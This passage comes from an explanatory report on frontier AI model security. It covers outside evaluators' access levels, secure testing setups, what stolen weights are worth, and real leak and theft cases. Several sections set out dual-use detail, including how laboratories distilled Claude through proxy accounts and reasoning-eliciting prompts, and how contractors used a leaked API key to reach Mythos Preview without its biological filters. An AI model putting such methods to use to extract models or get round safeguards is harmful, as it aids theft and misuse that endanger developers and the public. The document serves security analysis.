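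Access Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and more time. Charnock and colleagues would consider granting it when a model shows an exceptionally large jump in ability and the decision to release the model depends on the results, or once better privacy technology makes this level of access safe.

They think leading companies could offer Level 2 now. Companies have already provided most of its tools at one time or another, including further training on an evaluator's own data and access to probabilities. The proposal is reasonable, since the extra exposure is modest and the gain in accuracy could be large. But a company that has offered each tool separately has not shown that it can safely offer all of them together, for a month, to several evaluators.

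Even Level 1 needs care, because someone who stole the evaluator's login could use a model with no safety training or filters and do a good deal of harm without obtaining the weights.

### The RUSI taskforce

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce to work out how developers could give evaluators access safely. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert published the taskforce's findings in May 2026 in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

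The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Its report draws on the views of 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists, policy researchers and staff of frontier developers. Members and other specialists reviewed drafts in January and February 2026. Google supported the project. The taskforce considered only closed models and left out access by regulators and the police.

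Its main product is a matrix that sets kinds of access against kinds of risk. A high rating means that the access is a main way for the harm to happen, and a low rating means that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Alteration of the model | Evasion of safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
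| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See test data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, because a tampered model could affect everyone who uses it. The right to ask the model questions has one high rating, for evasion of safeguards, but this partly reflects legitimate work, since developers often ask evaluators to look for such weaknesses. The bottom row is the most useful for a small nonprofit, because an evaluator that never holds weights may still have a list of the model's known flaws on a laptop.

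Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their examples come from other settings, such as the theft of customer data through a sales chatbot. One exception is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which did involve outside researchers. Hurel and colleagues classify it as accidental exposure, although someone must have uploaded the file. The matrix is a sensible checklist of what could go wrong, but it does not show how often these things happen to evaluators.

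The taskforce recommends that developers and evaluators agree on common terms for levels of access, and offers Charnock and colleagues' three levels as one option. It also wants them to share standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, and wants the matrix revised regularly as evidence of real incidents accumulates. It makes both sides responsible for security but assigns most of the technical measures to the developer. RUSI's online summary adds that security concerns should not get in the way of evaluations that are critical for safety.

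Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 British government paper that found that evaluators struggle to get the information they need. The reasons included worries about security and commercial secrets, and the lack of any established way to share the information.

### Secure facilities and remote access

Defenders of strict controls reply that researchers can study a model without taking a copy of it away. Other industries already let outsiders read sensitive documents in a supervised room, and an AI developer could do something similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean rooms", isolated digital environments where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of a leak.

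Remote study of a model's internals also works in practice. Michaelov and colleagues mention two services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, that let researchers examine the internal states of open-weight models on remote computers for free. A developer could offer the same for a closed model, but they know of none that does.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) went further, using the same kind of hardware as OPAQUE's system to keep the weights secret from the evaluator and the test questions secret from the developer. Evaluators worry that a developer will see their questions and train on them, perhaps by accident, which would make the test useless.

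Each side first checks the hardware's signed fingerprint of the running software. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. Each side reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blanked out, and nothing runs until both approve. The machine runs the test, releases the results and shuts down.

In the main trial, AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before. The trial went well beyond a 2024 pilot, which ran five test questions on GPT-2, an old, freely available model. The encryption increases computation by less than 5%.

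The trial was still limited. It used a small model on a single Nvidia chip, while a frontier model needs many. AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of Google's software, because rewriting the proprietary parts would have taken too long. It also had to trust Google a great deal, since Google owned the model, ran the data centre and verified the fingerprint. Most importantly, AVERI only sent questions and read answers, so the trial showed how to keep a black-box test secret but not how to give an outsider white-box access.

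Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than the hardware. Google can assign lawyers and engineers to that work, but a small evaluator may have neither to spare. They also observed that evaluators who obtain frontier weights tend to be the developer's employees or have close relationships with it. A new nonprofit has no such relationship, though it may be the evaluator most willing to criticise the developer.

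Suppose the 12-person nonprofit sends two researchers to a developer's secure site for 20 business days. That takes 40 of the roughly 240 working days its staff have in a month, or one-sixth, and the nonprofit also has to cover travel and legal fees. If the legal agreement takes three months and the developer allows one week for testing before release, the nonprofit will be too late to take part. Standard contracts and a named contact at the developer, which Charnock and colleagues recommend or draw from other industries, would shorten the wait.

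Secure access also makes results harder to check. A scientist who doubts a finding about an Olmo model can download the same files and repeat the work. If the finding came from a closed model studied in a secure facility, she has to negotiate access first, and by then the developer may have withdrawn that version.

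## What a stolen model is worth compared with stolen money

The arguments for and against strict controls both depend on how much a thief gains from a copy of the weights. Stolen money is worth roughly as much to a thief as to its owner, because it buys the same things for both. A model, however, might earn its owner billions and be nearly useless to a thief who has only a laptop. Copying a model that cost $100 million to train therefore doesn't necessarily make someone $100 million richer, although people often use the training cost to estimate the thief's gain.

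### Four kinds of value

Four quantities could each be taken as the value of a model. The table compares them with the $80,000 that the 12-person nonprofit had set aside for its server.

| Kind of value | $80,000 in the bank | A model |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost: what the owner spent to get it | $80,000 | Chips, salaries, data and failed experiments |
| Exclusive earnings: what the owner gains because nobody else has it | $80,000 | The sales it would lose if a rival had the same model |
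| Value to the thief: what a particular thief gains from taking it | $80,000, less the cost of hiding it | Depends on the thief's hardware, customers and alternatives |
| Harm to others: what misuse would cost everyone else | Usually little | Anything from nothing to a catastrophe |

The first three figures are almost the same for money but can differ by a factor of a thousand for a model. A charity can therefore set a dollar limit for two-person approval of payments and be fairly confident that it reflects what is at stake.

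A stolen model's worth can mean its development cost, the owner's earnings from exclusive access, its value to a thief or the harm it could do to others, and each needs different evidence. Estimates of training computation help with development cost, and sales figures help with exclusive earnings. The value to a thief depends mostly on how soon a free model catches up and whether the thief has another way to get the same abilities. Tests of dangerous abilities help assess harm to others, which can justify protecting a model even if no thief could make money from it.

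### What a model costs to make

Developers rarely publish a breakdown of the hundreds of millions of dollars that their best closed models cost. Outsiders therefore estimate how many arithmetic operations went into training a model and work out the cost of the chips from that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes estimates for many models, given in operations rather than dollars.

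A rough conversion is possible. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum for an Nvidia H100, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million. The table applies the same conversion to five of Epoch AI's estimates. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

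| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated operations | Rough chip cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $46 million | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $690 million | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $92 million | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $6 million | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 148.2 |

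The cost of developing a model is a poor guide to what a stolen copy is worth. Grok 4 appears to have taken about 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later and scored slightly higher. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 still took more than eight times as much computation. By early 2026, a thief who wanted a model as good as Grok 4 could have downloaded Kimi K2.5 for free.

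There are fewer estimates for newer closed models, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of Claude's training computation have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which would cost under $140 million on the assumptions above.

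That total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The disclosure may therefore leave out the models a thief would most want.

Stealing a model saves the thief only what it would cost to produce an equally good one at the time of the theft. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that cost $140 million could be matched a year later for about $47 million. A competitor who stole it at that point would save at most that amount.

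### Weights, code and know-how

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, although he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If he is right, methods matter more relative to weights than a comparison of training costs would suggest.

A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical losses, between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Most of the improvement apparently came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below both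 o1 and o3.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same trend more generally, with improvements increasingly coming from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A thief therefore wants the finished weights, because a copy saved at the end of pretraining would lack much of what makes the model useful, and the thief would need to know how to add it.

A stolen training method could easily be worth more than stolen weights to a competitor that trains its own large models. Weights lose value as better models appear, while a good method carries over to later models. If the method halves the computation needed for a $140 million training run, it saves the competitor $70 million on that run and perhaps a similar amount on the next.

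Training code is worth something in between. It contains working versions of many of the methods, but it may not explain why the engineers made each choice or which alternatives they tried and dropped. A competitor with skilled staff can often work that out. The code's value also depends on how much it differs from what others have published, and for many nonprofits the difference is small.

Lower training costs also mean that more organisations could use a stolen method. backslashN raised this worry about international agreements, some of which would let algorithmic progress become public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use it. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a frontier model, there may be many more such clusters than the planners assumed.

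Anthropic already treats know-how as worth protecting. In October 2026 it gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, unusually good access to evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company could also make such cuts for less respectable reasons, but METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk.

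Even a single number about training can be sensitive. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that developers usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the company's figures hurt it competitively, but thought the subject had become too important for secrecy.

### What exclusive possession earns

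A frontier model can earn its owner far more than it cost to train. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, or about $5.4 billion a month.

Most revenue from Claude comes from recent models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a breakdown of what customers of the payment-card company Ramp spent on each Claude model in July 2026. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of the spending, Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%, and Opus 4.5, which was about eight months old, for 0.7%. If Ramp's customers were typical, Opus 4.8 brought in roughly $1.5 billion that month and Opus 4.5 about $38 million. They may not be typical, and one month's figures cannot show how each model's sales rose and fell.

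These are also total sales, and a theft would not remove all of them. Anthropic would still have Opus 4.8, its data centres, its software and its customers. The theft would cost it only the sales that went elsewhere because somebody else had the model, plus whatever it lost by cutting prices in response.

Competition from free models also limits what an exclusive model can earn. Cloutier and colleagues consider the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Customers still paid Anthropic, so they evidently wanted more than a model that can do the job. They may value a small advantage in quality, or prefer a supplier that offers good support. A thief with a copy of the weights gets the quality but none of the supplier's other advantages.

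### How long a copy stays ahead

A stolen model loses most of its commercial value once anyone can download one that is just as good. In the best recent measurements, this happens between four and ten months after the original's release.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the most capable models by an average of four months on its capabilities index between January and May 2026. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 159.4. The average lag had been around three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*.

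The lag between open-weight and closed models is longer for some abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its tests of hacking skill, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

Government testers have reached similar conclusions about hacking. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the slightly older GLM-5.2 and put it four to seven months behind. Its earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so a criminal who wanted the best hacking model would still have had a reason to steal one.

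The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what customers would notice. Eight months is therefore a reasonable lag to use in the illustration below, though it may overstate the stolen model's value to the thief.

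All these lags are measured from the closed model's release. A thief who takes an unreleased model also gains the months before release, and a leading developer may use its best model internally for some time before selling it. While that model's abilities are still secret, no comparable open-weight model will be available to download, unless open-weight developers are further along than people think.

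### Running and selling a copy

A thief needs enough hardware to run the model. Developers of closed models usually keep secret how large the models are, but Tunguz, an investor, reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights occupy 2.8 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief needs at least 35 chips to hold the weights, plus some extra memory to run the model. Five servers with eight chips each would be enough.

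At $2 per chip-hour, renting those 40 chips costs about $58,000 a month. A company or a successful criminal gang can easily afford that, but it pays for only one running copy. A thief who wanted thousands of paying customers would need many more. Renting also leaves records with the cloud company. A criminal might avoid that by running the model on a hijacked cloud account, as long as the victim didn't notice the charges.

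In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models within a year or less. A thief willing to wait that long can avoid most of the expense, and has little reason to steal a model and rent 40 chips to run it.

Open-weight models also limit what a thief can charge. Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median open-weight frontier model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest cost roughly 90% less. A thief selling a stolen model has to offer one that is noticeably better or cheaper than these.

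Selling a stolen model openly would be risky. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can order a company to stop using a stolen trade secret, compensate the owner for its losses and give up any unjust gains. Individuals can also go to prison for trade secret theft. The owner might notice the theft if the new product answered unusual questions exactly as the stolen model did. Large customers often ask suppliers where their software comes from, and a supplier with no training records would struggle to answer.

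The law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. A nonprofit that left unreleased weights in a public folder might have no trade secret to defend, so basic access controls can add to a model's legal value as well as its security. A developer cannot claim weights it has published as a trade secret.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A competitor with its own chips and engineers may be able to distil a model instead of stealing its weights. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a warning accusing six China-based companies of distillation. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns against Claude to seven China-based laboratories.

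Anthropic gave the number of exchanges, each a request and its answer, for five of them.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

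The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges averaged about 860,000 a day, roughly half Alibaba's average. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

Laboratories reached Claude through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or use login keys stolen from real customers. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then trained its Qwen models on the transcripts. The reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.

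Among other laboratories, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic believes MiniMax used the service to harvest customers' conversations. For ten days, Moonshot sold Claude's abilities without having Claude's weights. It forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them.

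Distillation can be cheap. If each exchange cost an average of five cents, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million at full price, and less if some were bought with stolen cards. The real average could be much higher, since long coding tasks use far more text than short questions. Anthropic says distillation takes a fraction of the time, computing power and money needed for independent development. In its own experiments, Anthropic got significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

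Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and outsiders cannot check how it identified them. The three agencies' warning makes the general accusation more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from American developers. The counts also measure effort, so they do not show how much of Qwen's ability came from Claude.

Distillation is least useful for the models a thief might want most. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. Fable is public but has stronger safeguards on hacking. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American one because it judged their safeguards weaker. A developer can therefore make distillation harder by restricting who can use a model, but this also makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

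A student model trained on another model's answers does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic found that this kind of training, called distillation, can bring a model closer to dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the collected answers contain little on those subjects. Protecting the weights does not remove that risk, because distillation requires only the answers.

### An illustration

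The following calculation uses invented numbers. A thief gains $5 million a month from a stolen model, and an open-weight model matches it eight months after its release. The thief steals it in month two. The most the thief can gain, before running costs, is:

$5 million × (8 − 2) = $30 million

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the thief profits immediately and earns the full $5 million a month until a free model catches up. If the gain fell steadily to zero over those six months, the total would be $15 million. Running costs of $1 million a month would reduce that to $9 million.

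The length of the lag matters just as much. If an open-weight model caught up after four months, the upper limit would be $10 million. A thief who stole the same model two months before its release and could use it at once would have ten months and could gain up to $50 million.

Suppose another thief takes $30 million from a bank account. This thief needs no chips, engineers or customers, and has the full amount immediately. But banks can trace and freeze the money, and the thief can spend it only once. If frozen accounts and money launderers' fees took a third, the thief would keep $20 million.

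Nobody can freeze a copied file, and the thief can use it continuously or sell it to several buyers. But each sale makes the model less exclusive, which lowers the price the next buyer will pay. Even a sole buyer might hesitate, because the seller could easily keep a copy and sell it again. Most thieves would probably prefer $30 million in cash to weights with a theoretical value of $30 million.

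The victims' losses differ more than the thieves' gains. The owner of the bank account loses $30 million, less anything the bank recovers. The model's owner still has the model, and could lose much more or much less than $30 million. Based on the rough sales figure above, losing 1% of Opus 4.8's sales for six months would cost Anthropic about $90 million. If the thief used the model privately and took no customers, Anthropic might lose no sales.

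### A criminal, a competitor and a state

The $5 million a month applies to a company with products to sell. A criminal gang would usually gain much less. Suppose a gang makes an extra $200,000 a month by using the stolen model for fraud and hacking, and spends $58,000 a month on chips. Over six months it would gain about $850,000 after paying for the chips.

A stolen model is worth only what it adds to the tools a gang already has, and those tools are improving. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A gang that can download such a model will pay less for a stolen one that is only slightly better.

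Thieves might make more money from extortion than from using a stolen model. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group who copy a company's data and threaten to publish it unless the company pays. The ransom for stolen weights would depend on how much the owner earns from having exclusive use of the model, which is far more than the gang could earn by running it. A developer might pay millions to keep a new model secret, although it could never be sure that the gang had deleted its copy. A nonprofit that plans to publish its model next month would have little reason to pay.

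For a competitor, the value of theft depends mainly on how much it adds to what distillation already provides. Suppose the stolen weights would be worth $30 million, and distillation would provide 70% of that benefit, or $21 million, at a cost of $7.5 million. The competitor would then gain $13.5 million from distillation. Theft would add at most $16.5 million, which the competitor would have to weigh against the risk of lawsuits, prison sentences and lost customers.

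Theft could add more than this if the competitor used the weights to train its next model, because it could collect as much of the stolen model's reasoning as its chips could produce. That advantage could last beyond month eight, but it would fade as the competitor's own models improved.

A state that steals a model could gain a military or intelligence advantage, and it may not care about sales or lawsuits. Nobody has a sensible way to put a figure such as $5 million a month on that advantage. Suppose the state steals a restricted hacking model six months before anything comparable is free to download. It could use those months to break into foreign networks and then stay inside them for years, and much of the benefit would outlast the model's lead.

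A state can also search a stolen model that a rival government relies on for inputs that make it fail. The results would be useful for as long as the rival kept using the model, even if a better one was free to download. But a state whose companies already have strong models would gain less from another, and might prefer the methods. The value of a stolen model to a state is very uncertain, but the $30 million illustration could easily be a hundred times too low.

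### When a model is as valuable as money

A recent or unreleased frontier model can be worth as much as a large sum of money to a thief who can run it and has no cheap substitute. Some competitors and most capable states fit that description, so a leading company has good reason to guard its weights at least as carefully as its bank accounts. An ordinary criminal would usually do better with the cash, unless the model's owner was willing to pay a ransom.

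Most old models are worth little to a thief. By July 2026 customers were spending very little on Opus 4.5, and Kimi K2.6 had overtaken it on Epoch AI's index in April. A thief who copied Opus 4.5 that summer would have gained little, however much it had cost to train. The developer might still want to protect it if a thief could learn something about newer models from the file.

For the 12-person nonprofit, cost is even more clearly a poor measure of what a thief gains from a stolen model. Its small model cost $400,000 in the earlier accounting example, but a copy is worth almost nothing to a thief if free models are as good, and nothing once the nonprofit has published it. A thief who took the $80,000 for the server would gain the full amount.

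A small model can be valuable if nothing similar is available. A drug company might be interested in an unpublished model that predicts protein folding unusually well, and a thief might be able to recover some confidential medical records from a model trained on them.

If a developer gives a nonprofit a copy of an unreleased frontier model to test, that copy could be worth more to a thief than everything the nonprofit owns.

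## How well approvals and access limits have prevented theft

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an outsider broke into a frontier developer and took a complete set of weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft up to December 2025. The closest case since then is the October 2026 break-in at Fireworks AI, which exposed incomplete weights belonging to some of its customers. This record is only weak evidence that approvals and access limits work, and the losses that did become public are more informative about which controls fail.

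### Why silence is weak evidence

Because a copied file leaves no gap for reconciliation to find, an absence of reported thefts is weaker evidence for weights than for money.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has copied a particular developer's weights, and then learns that no theft has come to light. Let d be the chance that a theft would have become public by now. The observer's new estimate should be:

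0.2 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8]

If we start with a 20% estimate that a theft has happened, learning of no theft should lower it by an amount that depends on how likely a theft is to come to light. If that chance is 95%, as it might be for a large sum missing from a bank account, the estimate falls to about 1%. If the chance is 30%, the estimate falls only to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but the chance is probably low for weights, because the owner may never notice the copy and a state that steals a model to use it in secret has good reason to hide the theft.

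Owners may also detect a break-in without disclosing it publicly. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data.

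If no thefts are recorded, that might also be because few capable thieves have tried, in which case the controls have not been tested much. A competitor that can distil a model, or download one nearly as good, has less reason to try to break in.

Known losses are an unrepresentative sample because they probably exclude thefts carried out quietly and competently. Most came to light when a copy appeared on the internet, prosecutors brought charges or somebody tipped off the owner.

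### Two leaks of shared weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The leaker's identity is not public, but Meta had given the files only to people it had approved, so the copy probably came from one of them or from someone they had given access.

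Meta checked applicants' identities before sending them the weights of its first LLaMA model. Approved applicants received the whole file, and only the licence terms then restricted them from posting it online. The leak was discoverable without a monitoring system because anyone could download the leaked weights. Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023, so the leak probably did the company little lasting harm.

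In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. He added that the copy carried a watermark, which is hidden information that identifies where a file came from.

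Mistral's model leaked when a customer's employee who had the file uploaded it, apparently without needing anyone's approval. A strict two-person rule for Mistral's own staff would not have prevented the leak, because the copying happened at the customer's end. A watermark can help an owner trace a leak and may deter recipients from leaking, but it does not stop anyone from copying the file.

These cases show that outsiders permitted to hold a file are a risk, but they are poor evidence of how well Meta or Mistral protected the models they did not share.

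### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case involves technical documents rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in May 2019. He began taking files three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres used to train large AI models, and some covered chip designs.

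Ding was an employee with access to Google's network, so he did not have to break in. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

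Google caught part of this. According to the 2024 indictment, it detected another upload in early December 2023 and questioned Ding, who said he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor event in Beijing. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first of them. Google had the records all along, but it neither blocked the transfer of confidential files to a personal account nor checked the earlier logs as soon as the first alert came in.

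An egress limit would have been almost useless against him. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about three months to send. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, 2,000 pages would total 200 megabytes and take about 27 minutes.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret verdict but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that by October Ding was appealing his conviction and the US government had sanctioned his company and four investment entities linked to it.

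In the same ruling, the judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding's defence against the espionage charges, but it is not reassuring about the controls, because a disorganised thief took documents from Google for about a year. Google has far more money and security staff than almost any other organisation that trains models.

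### The contractors who used Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were using its models without permission. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies, which supply people to rate and write answers for training, had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform. The contractors obtained an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable.

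The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, Mythos Preview was reachable without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Anthropic reported that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data.

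News stories from the same month probably describe the same episode, although they do not mention the flaw in the data-collection platform. Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group worked out where the model was hosted partly from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

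The contractors were insiders in the broad sense that they had real accounts and a real job, but the job did not include Mythos Preview. Least privilege failed because a key obtained on one platform gave access to models that its users did not need. The company also failed to detect the access itself, and the warning came from outside.

From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors could use Anthropic's models with the biological filters off. The vendors vetted these people, but Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got hired. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it said that discovering the problem made it more likely that it had similar ones it did not know about.

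### Using a model and holding its weights

The contractors in the Mythos Preview case could send the model questions and read its answers, but it ran on computers Anthropic controlled, and they never had a copy of it. When Anthropic cancelled their access, they kept only the answers they had saved. Cancelling access would not have stopped someone with a copy of the weights from using the model.

Someone with unauthorised access could still do harm by getting help with an attack in an afternoon, or by collecting answers for distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts that produce a real improvement in a high-risk skill. An automated program could gather that many in two weeks at about 30 an hour, which is not a high rate. The reports give no sign that the contractors did this.

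The only access limit that visibly held in these cases was letting people use a model without giving them its weights. Meta and Mistral had given people the weights file, and both files ended up online. Anthropic's contractors could use the model but not read the file, and the weights did not leak. This is weak evidence, because it is only one case and the contractors may never have tried to get the weights. It does fit the reasoning behind the control, which is that someone with a leaked password should be able to get some answers from the model but not copy it.

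### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers, including China's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) carried the same finding. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-step scale, a level meant to stop criminal syndicates but not states.

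Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. The objection has some force, because a reviewer without that access has to rely on public documents, interviews and inference. The reviewer could rate a company too low by missing a control, or too high by trusting one that doesn't work. The public also knows the ratings only from unnamed people and hasn't seen the evidence behind them.

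Anthropic had already said much the same about states, though. It does not aim to protect its weights from state attackers or sophisticated insiders, and it acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently withstand state attackers who use previously unknown flaws. The dispute about RAND's access therefore matters mainly for whether the companies have reached level 3 or fall just short. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders already counts against a full level 3.

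The ratings also suggest slow progress. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most developers were between levels 2 and 3. If that guess and the new ratings are both about right, the two leading companies improved by less than one level in almost three years, while their models became far more valuable to thieves. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent because it is using more computing suppliers, models are improving faster than defences, and each legitimate route it closes to would-be copiers makes theft more attractive.

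In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The company cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless a rule allows it.

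Reducing the number of accounts with standing access and blocking transfers by default were both good choices. Fewer accounts leave fewer people to bribe and fewer passwords to steal, and a default block stops transfers that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic has not published figures that would show the effect, such as how many accounts had access before and after the changes.

### When a supplier controls the machines

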